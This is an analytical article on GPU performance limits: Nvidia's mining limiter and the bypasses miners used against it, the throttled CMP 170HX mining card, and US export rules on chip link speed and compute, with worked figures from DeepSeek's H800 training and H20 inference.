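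Two newer cards, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, had a third version of the limiter, which resisted QuickMiner. Less than two weeks later, NiceHash released an update that gave those cards 90% of their full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

Nvidia then issued a driver that restored the limit, but Guru3D pointed out that miners could stay on the previous driver, version 512.77, which allowed the full unlock. They could have done the same in March 2021. Gamers need new drivers for new games, but a miner running one program all day can use the same driver for years.

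The RTX 3080 Ti had the limiter from its launch, and three outlets measured it at different stages:

| When | What changed | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | NBMiner set to 69% | 55 MH/s | 72 MH/s | UNIKO's Hardware |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's full unlock | 77 MH/s | 108–110 MH/s | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2022 | Nvidia's own driver without the limiter | 75 MH/s | over 103 MH/s | PC Gamer |

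The last row comes from PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. Its testers had to mine a different currency, with an algorithm nearly identical to Ethereum's, because Ethereum had stopped needing miners in September 2022, when it switched from proof of work to proof of stake. The next month Nvidia released a driver without the limiter and didn't mention the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). TechPowerUp saw the removal as an attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer thought this made little sense, because mining was far from profitable even at the higher rate.

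### Did the limiter achieve anything?

If the limiter was meant to be impossible for owners to remove, it failed. Nvidia itself broke the first version in under three weeks, and outsiders broke most of the rest within 15 months of the RTX 3060's launch. As far as is publicly known, none of them had to open a card or steal a signing key.

The limiter still cost miners money. If a miner had started using an LHR card in late May 2021 and installed each bypass as it came out, the card would have run at 50% of full speed for about 12 weeks, 70% for 38 weeks and full speed for 19 weeks before Ethereum ended mining in mid-September 2022. Over the whole period, it would have lost about a quarter of its possible hashes.

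The loss of income was probably larger than that, because the limiter slowed cards during the more profitable months. At Smith's figure of $5 a day, an unlimited RTX 3060 earned roughly 10 cents a day per MH/s in March 2021. Tom's Hardware put an RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day in May 2022, or roughly 3 cents per MH/s. By the time miners could restore full speed, each MH/s earned less than a third as much. A card that would have paid for itself in three months at full speed needed at least six at half speed, and in such a volatile business that delay could decide whether a miner bought it.

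Although the limiter reduced mining returns, LHR cards could still earn some income, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance*. Miners could also buy the RTX 3090, which had no limiter, or second-hand cards that predated the limiter.

Ethereum adjusted its mining difficulty to the combined speed of all miners, so the total payout stayed about the same however fast they worked. If Nvidia had halved every miner's speed, each would have earned roughly as much as before. The limiter could therefore only make some cards less attractive to miners than others. In AI work, a chip at half speed produces half as many tokens, regardless of how fast other chips run.

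Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the limiter's effect on card prices or supply. Thacker (2021), writing for a computer graphics site when Nvidia announced the LHR cards, doubted that they would improve availability. He had checked Amazon's British site for the RTX 3060 because that card had a limiter from the start.

Graphics card prices fell later, but the timing suggests another cause. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that they had been declining steadily since at least the beginning of 2022. Miners had already recovered 70% of the speed by then, so the limiter was weaker than it had been during the shortage. Ethereum's price had also dropped to half its peak by May 2022, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. That drop would have reduced demand from miners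 with or without the limiter.

Limited and unlimited versions of the RTX 3080 existed side by side in the second half of 2021. A researcher could still compare their resale prices to estimate how much miners were willing to pay to avoid the limiter, though the comparison wouldn't show how many more cards reached gamers.

Nvidia also tried to draw miners away from gaming cards with a separate product line, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP). These had no display outputs and, according to Wuebbling, used chips that didn't meet the specifications for gaming cards. They were poor value at first. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared the CMP 90HX, at 86 MH/s and 320 watts, with an RTX 3080 without the limiter, at 98 MH/s and 224 watts. The smallest model, the 30HX, reached 26 MH/s, less than the 30 MH/s of an RTX 3060 Ti with the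 limiter fully working.

Revenue from Nvidia's dedicated mining cards, which Xing takes from the company's financial reports, was $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million in the four quarters of the fiscal year that ended in January 2022. It began to fall in the quarter when NBMiner released its partial bypass. That may be a coincidence, but a bypass on gaming cards would have made dedicated mining cards harder to sell.

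### Running AI on a mining card

The most powerful CMP model, the CMP 170HX, is more relevant to AI than the limiter itself because Nvidia made it from the same chip as the A100 accelerator. It has 70 active processing blocks, compared with the A100's 108, and almost the same memory bandwidth, which mining needs. Nvidia didn't want the card to compete with the A100 in other work, so it had to slow nearly everything except mining, the reverse of its task with the gaming cards.

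It did this mainly by slowing one instruction, the fused multiply-add, which computes $a \times b + c$ in a single step and counts as two operations. Neural networks and scientific programs use it constantly, but mining works on integers and doesn't need the floating-point version. Independent tests by Xing and niconiconi gave nearly the same results. The table gives rates in trillions of operations per second, and its right-hand column shows what the card's active circuits should deliver.

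| Type of arithmetic | Measured | Expected without a throttle |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, fused multiply-add | 0.39 | 12.6 |
| 32-bit, separate multiply and add | 6.2–6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16-bit, standard arithmetic units | about 42 | 50.5 |
| 64-bit, fused multiply-add | 0.18 | 6.3 |
| 32-bit integer | 12.5 | about 13 |

The first two rows show how narrow the throttle was. Nvidia had slowed the fused multiply-add instruction to 1/32 of its normal speed but left separate multiply and add instructions at full speed. The card has 4,480 arithmetic units for 32-bit numbers, each able to start 1.41 billion instructions per second, for a total of 6.3 trillion per second. A program that multiplies and adds separately gets one operation from each instruction, so it reaches the full 6.3 trillion operations per second.

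For programs limited by memory, avoiding that instruction was enough. After niconiconi changed two lines in FluidX3D, a fluid simulator, it ran 3.4 times as fast, reaching 90% of the speed of a real A100. Another simulation, which needs even less arithmetic per byte, ran well without changes.

Language models fared worse, especially during prefill. Xing ran a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for the card's 8 gigabytes of memory. He calculated expected speeds by scaling down measurements from an A100, based on the mining card's processing blocks for prefill and its memory bandwidth for decode. Without the fused instruction, prefill reached only 14% to 45% of the expected speed. Decode reached 39% to 78% before any change to the software. After the change, it reached at least half the expected speed on the compressed versions of the model.

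Xing suspects that prefill was so slow because programs couldn't use the card's Tensor Cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices, and niconiconi's tests also suggested this. Decode slowed less because the card kept its memory bandwidth.

Software was the other obstacle, because common AI frameworks and mathematical libraries contain thousands of routines that depend on the fused instruction. Removing it from a small program is easy, but Xing found no practical way to remove it from PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use. A company with thousands of cards could pay engineers to write its own routines, but it would still be limited by the cards' small memory and by a connection to the host that carries less than a gigabyte per second.

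Nvidia set many of these limits with fuses, and in 2023 niconiconi thought firmware signing would probably prevent anyone from removing them with a modified BIOS. The limits held for almost five years. In June 2026, according to the Taiwanese site KOCPC, Jon Pry of Arizona State University disclosed a flaw in the chip's security processor that let software remove them without a signing key or any physical work on the card.

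A month later, a user on Nvidia's developer forum posted benchmarks of eight unlocked cards in the thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Fused 32-bit arithmetic was back at 12.6 trillion operations per second, 16-bit work on the Tensor Cores reached 163 trillion, and each card had 64 gigabytes of usable memory instead of 8. The benchmarks don't fully support KOCPC's claim that the attack removed every restriction. 8-bit integer arithmetic still ran at 44 trillion operations per second, just over a quarter of the 16-bit speed, whereas on an A100 it runs at twice the 16-bit speed.

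## 2022–2023: Export chips with slower links between chips

Nvidia locked the CMP 170HX to protect its own sales. In 2022 it got another reason to slow its chips when the US government restricted sales of its fastest accelerators to China. Nvidia responded with export versions that did arithmetic as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek bought some of these chips and later published a detailed account of how it had trained a large model on them.

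### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the rule on 7 October 2022, and the rule's limits on chips took effect two weeks later. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm Arent Fox, explains that exporters needed a licence to send the listed chips to China and that BIS would normally refuse to grant one.

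A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two thresholds. For arithmetic, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) multiplied the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operations. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. For links, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, totalled over both directions of every connection except those to the chip's working memory.

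*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) says that BIS kept the limits narrow to cover only the items of greatest concern. Link speed helped BIS identify these items. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) cites the view of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that chips with fast links are especially suited to the large clusters that train and run AI models. A gaming card with fast arithmetic but slow links therefore needed no licence.

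Kendler also told exporters that the controls depended on a chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. A vendor could comply with a workload-agnostic limit, which applies to every program on the chip, and didn't have to recognize AI programs as Nvidia's limiter had tried to recognize mining.

The words "or are programmable to have" ruled out the weakest kinds of throttle. If Nvidia had sold ordinary A100s to China with a driver that limited their links to 400 GB/s, the buyer could have replaced the driver. The chips would still have been programmable to have 600 GB/s and so would have needed a licence. Signed firmware is a harder case because Nvidia could change it but the buyer couldn't, and the definition doesn't specify who has to be able to do the programming, so a cautious exporter would have wanted a limit that no software could lift.

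BIS told exporters to use the highest transfer rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and didn't ask anyone to try to unlock a chip. The strength of the limit therefore depended largely on the vendor's own claims and its fear of the penalties for breaking export law.

### The A800 and the H800

A month after the rule, Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Chinese computer sellers were advertising a new Nvidia accelerator, the A800. Its links ran at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

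Link speed was the only difference between the two chips, according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide from a company that sold servers with the A800. The A800 still performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 on the rule's measure of arithmetic, above the threshold. Its memory bandwidth was about 2,000 GB/s. Its total transfer rate, including the 64 GB/s connection to the host computer, was 464 GB/s, below the 600 GB/s threshold.

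In 2023, Nvidia also slowed the links on the H100, the A100's successor, and called the result the H800. Reports of its link speed differ. Data Center Dynamics, relaying a Reuters story, wrote that Nvidia had cut the rate by about half, to around 300 GB/s, and that the company wouldn't disclose the exact differences. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a cut from 900 to 400 GB/s for the SXM version, a module that sits directly on the server's board. The paper is by DeepSeek engineers who worked with the chip.

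The H100 also comes as a PCIe card, which plugs into an ordinary expansion slot and has links of 600 GB/s. Half of that is 300 GB/s, so the press figure may have been based on the PCIe card, or it may have been a rough estimate. The better-supported figure for the SXM version, which DeepSeek used for training, is 400 GB/s. Zhao and colleagues add that the H800 was slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for language models.

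Nvidia hasn't explained how it built the limit in. The US government restricted the A100 in late August 2022, and Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 went into production in the third quarter. A new chip design takes years, so the A800 was almost certainly an A100 with something switched off. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, also thought it looked like a repackaged A100. The A100 gets its 600 GB/s from twelve links of 50 GB/s each, and the H100 gets its 900 GB/s from eighteen. On either chip, eight links would provide 400 GB/s. Fuses that disabled the other links would fit both these figures and Nvidia's statement.

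The HotHardware article *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that Nvidia had used something like its LHR lock. That comparison doesn't fit well, because the A800's links were slow for every program.

None of the accounts by Reuters, Lenovo Press and DeepSeek's engineers describes an A800 or H800 with its link speed restored. DeepSeek's is the most informative because the company had about two thousand H800s, engineers who wrote their own low-level chip instructions, and a strong reason to want faster links. But its papers treat the limit as a fixed property of the hardware. This suggests that the limit held, although a company that had unlocked export-controlled chips would have good reason not to publish that.

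The limit on the A800's links may be weaker now than it was in 2023. The CMP 170HX, which was unlocked through a flaw in June 2026, uses the same chip as the A100. If Nvidia limited the A800's links with the same kind of fuse, the flaw might also allow someone to restore their full speed, but this has not been shown.

### What the links carry

Engineers can divide a large model's work among chips in several ways. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. After every step, the chips exchange and average the corrections each copy has calculated for the model's weights. This requires sending a lot of data, but the chips can start sending some corrections while they're still calculating others.

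Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across several chips. Each chip calculates part of the layer's result, and the chips must combine the parts before starting the next layer. They exchange data many times per step, so operators usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip several whole layers and passes the results from chip to chip. It moves much less data, but some chips sit idle at the beginning and end of each step, when the pipeline is only partly full.

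A mixture-of-experts model adds another kind of traffic between chips. Many of its layers contain a large number of blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so at each of these layers the chips send every token's data to its experts and then collect the results.

Operators use the same methods to run a finished model. A cap on bandwidth barely slows the small messages common in decode, the stage when the model generates its output. Zhao and colleagues measured 3.33 microseconds to send 64 bytes over NVLink, Nvidia's link between chips in the same server. At the H800's bandwidth, transferring the bytes takes less than a billionth of a second of that time, and the rest is a fixed delay.

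For large volumes, the cost of a slower link depends on whether the chip can calculate while it communicates. Let $C$ be the time a step's arithmetic takes, $V$ the volume of data to exchange and $B$ the link speed. If the chip finishes its arithmetic before exchanging any data, the step takes

$$T = C + \frac{V}{B}$$

If it can do both at once, the step takes only as long as the slower of the two:

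$$T = \max\left(C,\; \frac{V}{B}\right)$$

Suppose each chip exchanges 12 gigabytes per step, counting both directions. The table shows how many milliseconds a step takes for two amounts of arithmetic.

| Link speed | Exchange alone | 40 ms of arithmetic, no overlap | 40 ms, full overlap | 20 ms of arithmetic, no overlap | 20 ms, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
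| 600 GB/s | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 900 GB/s | 13 | 53 | 40 | 33 | 20 |

With 40 milliseconds of arithmetic and no overlap, the 400 GB/s chip takes 17% longer than the 600 GB/s chip and 31% longer than the 900 GB/s chip. With full overlap, all three take the same time, because the exchange finishes before the arithmetic does. With full overlap but only 20 milliseconds of arithmetic, the exchange at 400 GB/s takes longer than the arithmetic, and the step takes 50% longer than on either of the faster chips.

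The same link speed limits a chip more when its arithmetic is faster. The H800 had about three times the A800's arithmetic speed but the same 400 GB/s link speed, so it had much less time to exchange data with other chips while its calculations ran.

### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

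Within a server, the chips communicated over NVLink. The 400 GB/s limit covers both directions combined, so each chip could send at most 200 GB/s, and DeepSeek achieved about 160 GB/s. Between servers, they used InfiniBand, a type of data-centre network, at 50 GB/s per chip.

Exchanging data between servers took about as long as the arithmetic, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if the two had not overlapped. DeepSeek's main solution was a schedule called DualPipe. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights. DualPipe pairs one batch in its forward pass with another in its backward pass, so that a chip can do arithmetic for one while the other's data is in transit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this overlapped nearly all of the communication with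 arithmetic.

The engineers also reduced the amount of data the links had to carry:

- They avoided tensor parallelism during training, because Zhao and colleagues considered it inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. To make the model fit without it, they had to save memory elsewhere, for instance by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.
- They restricted which experts a token could use. Each token goes to eight of a layer's 256 experts, which are spread over eight servers, but the eight chosen experts may be on no more than four of those servers. The data crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then distributes it to the right chips. In the worst case, this halves the InfiniBand traffic.
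- They sent the data to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the volume in that direction. The results came back in 16 bits to preserve accuracy.

To overlap data transfer with computation, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, or 15%, to moving data. Idle time in the pipeline also took about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step. Not all of this loss was due to the export limit, since a cluster of H100s would also have had to send data between servers and would probably have used a pipeline too.

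Each chip reached 432 trillion operations per second, about 44% of its 16-bit peak. Much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast, so the 44% figure somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used. DeepSeek didn't publish results for the same training run on H100s, so nobody can say exactly how much time the slower links added.

The figures suggest that NVLink wasn't the main bottleneck for traffic between experts. If a token's eight experts are on four servers, NVLink delivers two copies within each server for every copy that arrives over InfiniBand. It carries twice the data at 3.2 times the speed, so it would finish before InfiniBand. Faster NVLink would have helped little with this traffic, although it might have let DeepSeek choose a simpler design.

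Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek put eight InfiniBand cards in each server to compensate for the slower NVLink. Nvidia's own H100 server, the DGX H100, also has eight, so unrestricted buyers normally had just as many. The export limit applied to the accelerator, and DeepSeek could buy the same kind of network as everyone else.

The number of chips seems to have constrained DeepSeek more than the slower links did. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. If slower links had reduced DeepSeek's speed by a fifth, it could have made up the loss with a quarter more chips, provided it could get them.

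The H800's limit appears to have held without preventing the work it was meant to hinder. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was the strongest open base model at the time, and its chat version was comparable to leading closed models. The slower links probably reduced speed somewhat and certainly required more engineering effort. DeepSeek then spared others that effort by publishing its methods and some of its code. Before then, the slower links would have hindered a less skilled company more.

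### Running the finished model

DeepSeek also ran V3 on H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes separate groups of 32 chips for prefill and 320 for decode. By 2025 the decode group had shrunk to 144 chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about a competing system.

Decode depends heavily on links when the experts are spread over so many chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its speed. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts (the eight chosen ones and one that every token uses). The data for a token is about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way to an expert and two on the way back. Over InfiniBand, the exchange takes

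$$\frac{(1+2) \times 32 \times 9 \times 7{,}000 \text{ bytes}}{50 \text{ GB/s}} \approx 121 \text{ microseconds}$$

The chip works on two batches in turn, so each of the model's 61 layers needs two exchanges. That takes 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to at most 67 tokens per second. If 72 chips were connected at 900 GB/s in each direction, as in Nvidia's later GB200 racks, the same calculation would give a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second. Real systems are slower, especially in long conversations, where other computation takes most of the time.

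The H800's slower NVLink made little difference to this bound. NVLink connected only the eight chips in one server, so DeepSeek sent the decode traffic directly over InfiniBand, and an H100 cluster built the same way would have had the same 50 GB/s of bandwidth. The limit would matter far more on a rack of 72 linked chips, where the formula gives about 270 tokens per second at the H800's 200 GB/s in each direction, less than a quarter of the speed at 900 GB/s. A cap on link speed might therefore reduce the top response speed on newer hardware much more than it slowed DeepSeek's training.

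Software could recover part of that loss. DeepSeek-V3 can guess an extra token at each step and check the guess in parallel. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these guesses were right and that the method made generation 1.8 times as fast.

### Why the October 2023 rule ignored link speed

In October 2023, BIS replaced the test that Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 to pass. Hetzner said the change closed a loophole and reported that Nvidia's shares fell 4.7% that day.

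The new rule dropped the condition about links but kept the threshold of 4,800 for the arithmetic measure, which it named total processing performance (TPP). The A800's TPP was 4,992, just over the threshold. The H800's was about 15,800, based on the peak rate that DeepSeek's utilization figures imply. Both chips now needed a licence, no matter how slow their links were.

BIS required a licence only for chips that reached both the computing-speed and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could easily comply by selling the same chip with slower links. Its customers could hide much of the resulting delay by transferring data while the chips were computing. Scheduling cannot make up for a lower peak computing rate in the same way, because no schedule makes a chip perform more operations than its circuits allow.

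A limit on TPP alone would have left another way out. A vendor could divide an H800 into four smaller chips with a TPP of about 3,950 each, and a customer could buy four times as many. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more. The A100, at 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04. The H800, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19, and cutting it into quarters would leave its density unchanged. To get below the limit, a vendor would have to spread the same arithmetic over more than three times as much silicon, which would make each unit of computation more expensive. Other thresholds covered some less powerful chips, with an exception for exporters that notified BIS first.

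Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for how fast a chip can move data. Nvidia's next accelerator for China, the H20, had much slower arithmetic but kept fast memory and fast links.

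## 2023–2026: Why memory bandwidth can matter more than FLOP/s

The H20, which Nvidia made to fit the October 2023 rule, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H20 figures below come from *Together with SGLang* (2025), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs H20s in very large clusters.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
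| Peak rate, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 15% |
| Peak rate, 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 119% |
| NVLink bandwidth, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |

The rule's lower thresholds explain why Nvidia chose this arithmetic speed. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Tom's Hardware lists the same numbers in an article on a later Senate bill that reuses them. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just below the first threshold. If it has the same 814-square-millimetre chip as the H800, its density is about 2.9, just below the 3.2 required by the second. Memory bandwidth didn't count towards either threshold.

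The limit on the H20's arithmetic seems to have held. Engineers who run the chip have published detailed methods for getting more speed from it, and all of these engineers treat the slow arithmetic as fixed. How much the limit slows a language model depends on how many operations the model performs per byte it reads from memory.

### From one answer to many

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of weights. Suppose the table has $N \times K$ weights of 16 bits each and the chip is writing $M$ answers at once. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives the cost of one decode step as $2MNK$ operations and $2NK$ bytes of weights. Dividing one by the other gives the arithmetic intensity:

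$$I = \frac{2MNK}{2NK} = M \text{ operations per byte}$$

A large model has far more weights than on-chip memory can hold, so the chip has to fetch them again at every step. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes fetched, so the intensity becomes $2M$.

In the roofline formula, the ridge point is the intensity at which the limit on speed shifts from memory bandwidth to arithmetic. It equals $P/B$, the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts the ridge point at about 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 590 for the H100, both for 8-bit arithmetic. Below 74, memory bandwidth limits both chips and the H20 is faster. Above 590, arithmetic limits both and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. Between those values, arithmetic limits the H20 while memory bandwidth still limits the H100.

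Take a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each. That makes 70 GB, which fits on either chip. If the chip serves one user and reads nothing but the weights, its speed can't exceed

$$\frac{4{,}000 \text{ GB/s}}{70 \text{ GB}} \approx 57 \text{ tokens per second on the H20}$$

$$\frac{3{,}350 \text{ GB/s}}{70 \text{ GB}} \approx 48 \text{ tokens per second on the H100}$$

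Each token takes 140 billion operations. At 48 tokens per second, the H100 performs 6.7 trillion operations per second, about 0.3% of its 8-bit peak. The H20 uses 2.7% of its much lower peak. Nvidia could have removed most of the H20's remaining arithmetic units without slowing the answer for this user.

Real chips don't reach these speeds. According to *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026), even copying a large block of data achieves only 86% to 90% of the H200's advertised memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 used only 27% of its bandwidth when generating a single answer with a small model of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the L4, a cheaper and slower Nvidia card, used 81%. A mild cap on the H100's memory bandwidth might therefore not slow such a model. Larger models should come closer to the bound,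 because reading the weights takes up more of each step.

### Where arithmetic becomes the limit

With $M$ answers in progress, a chip running the 70 GB model still reads 70 GB per step but performs $M$ times as many operations. Arithmetic becomes the limit when $2M = P/B$, which happens at 37 answers on the H20 and 295 on the H100. Beyond 37 answers, the H20 can't produce more than about 2,100 tokens per second in total. The H100 reaches 4,800 with 100 answers and levels off at about 14,100.

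These crossover points leave out the key-value cache. Using Patel and Singh's figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, each conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 2.7 GB to what the chip reads at every step. The arithmetic intensity is then

$$I = \frac{140M}{70 + 2.7M} \text{ operations per byte}$$

As $M$ grows, this approaches 52, which is below even the H20's ridge point. Including the arithmetic on the cache would raise it by only about 8. With conversations this long, adding users never makes arithmetic the limit on either chip.

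| Length of each conversation | H20 limited by arithmetic from | H100 limited by arithmetic from |
|---|---|---|
| Cache left out | 37 answers | 295 answers |
| 1,000 tokens | about 45 answers | never |
| 8,000 tokens | never | never |

The chip may also run out of memory first. After loading the weights, an H20 has 26 GB left, enough for nine conversations of 8,000 tokens, and an H100 has room for three. Operators get around this by splitting the model across several chips, so each holds fewer weights and has room for more cache.

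Mixture-of-experts models push the crossover further out. Liu calculates it for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has about 18 times as many parameters as each token uses. For one user, the chips read only a small part of the model, but different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses 8 of a layer's 256 experts and the choices are evenly spread, the share of experts that a batch of $M$ tokens needs is

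$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{8}{256}\right)^M$$

For 64 tokens, that comes to 87%. The chips now read nearly the whole model, but each expert processes only a few of the tokens. Liu finds that, counting only the weights, the H20's crossover rises from 37 answers to about 670, in proportion to the ratio of total to active parameters. At 8,000 tokens per conversation, DeepSeek's attention method does a lot of arithmetic on its compact cache, which lowers the crossover to roughly 225.

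How many conversations an operator can serve at once depends on how the chips share the work. On 16 H20s, Liu calculates that memory runs out at about 70 conversations if every chip keeps a copy of the whole cache, and at about 644 if each chip keeps only the cache for its own conversations. He took the H20's speeds from its data sheet and hadn't yet compared the results with a running service.

### What operators measured

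LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) has the clearest evidence that slow arithmetic needn't slow decode. Engineers at LMSYS, which publishes work on the open-source model-serving program SGLang, ran a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on a server with eight H20s (a later version with 141 GB of memory each). Generating one answer at a time, the server produced up to 271 tokens per second, compared with a reported 383.7 on Nvidia's B300, the Blackwell Ultra accelerator. The B300 was therefore 1.42 times as fast, with 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed for the number formats the two systems used.

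That comparison somewhat favours the H20, because the engineers had tuned their software for it and took the B300 result from elsewhere. The H20 figure is also the best result from four prompt lengths, and the slowest result was 183 tokens per second. Still, if arithmetic had been the limit, tuning could not plausibly have made up for a 45-fold difference.

The H20 did much worse when it served many users at once. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports the speed of a DeepSeek model on H100s, and Zhang and colleagues report the speed of DeepSeek-R1 on H20s.

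| Tokens per second, per server of eight chips | H20 | H100 | H100 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 16,500 | 52,300 | 3.2 times |
| Decode | 5,700 | 22,300 | 3.9 times |

If memory bandwidth had been the only limit on decode, the H20 would have been ahead. Part of the gap comes from differences between the tests. The H100 test used prompts of 2,000 tokens and the H20 test used about 4,100, so the H20s had larger caches to read. The H100 system also had 96 chips, which let it put fewer experts on each one. These differences are too large to determine from the table how much of the gap comes from the chips, and they may explain why the gap is wider in decode than in prefill.

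But Zhang and colleagues found signs that arithmetic was limiting their own decode at large batch sizes. Like DeepSeek, they had the model guess tokens ahead, which takes extra arithmetic but hardly any extra memory reading. More guesses raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one answer per chip, but cut it from 675 to 554 with 32 answers per chip. At 32 answers on each of 16 chips, the system processes 512 answers at once and checks at least two tokens per answer in each step. This is beyond Liu's crossover points, so the measurement agrees with his calculation.

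An H20 operator can stay below the crossover by serving fewer users per chip. Ant Group's cheapest service runs 48 answers at once on each chip, which produces 714 tokens per second, or about 15 per user. Its fastest runs 12 at once, and each chip produces 423 tokens per second, or about 35 per user. The arithmetic limit therefore raises the cost of serving many users on H20s but does little to stop a few users from getting fast answers.

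Prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt, was still limited by FLOP/s. Reading an 8,000-token prompt with the 70 GB model takes 1,120 trillion operations, which requires at least 0.6 seconds on an H100 and 3.8 seconds on an H20. In the 2026 LMSYS tests, a million-token prompt took 43.7 seconds to process on four servers with 32 H20s.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". These criteria didn't include arithmetic speed, the basis of the 2023 rule. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

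Nvidia's filing gave no numerical thresholds. Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that its chips needed a licence if they had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. investingLive and TrendForce both took these figures from Reuters' summary of a Financial Times story, so their reports count as one second-hand account. The reported thresholds are far below the H20's 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which suggests a stricter test than Nvidia's wording implies. According to Fortune (2025), the licence requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

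The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued that month against letting China have the H20. It reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies were about to receive more than 1.3 million of the chips. That many H20s equal about 195,000 H100s in peak arithmetic but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. A regulator who counted only FLOP/s would have underestimated the fleet's decode capacity by a factor of up to eight.

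The think tank also reported that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. Training on H20s is expensive because it takes almost seven of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, but a company that can't buy H100s may still do it.

Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and supply commitments in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips. Fortune reported that the Trump administration signalled in late July that it might allow H20 sales after all.

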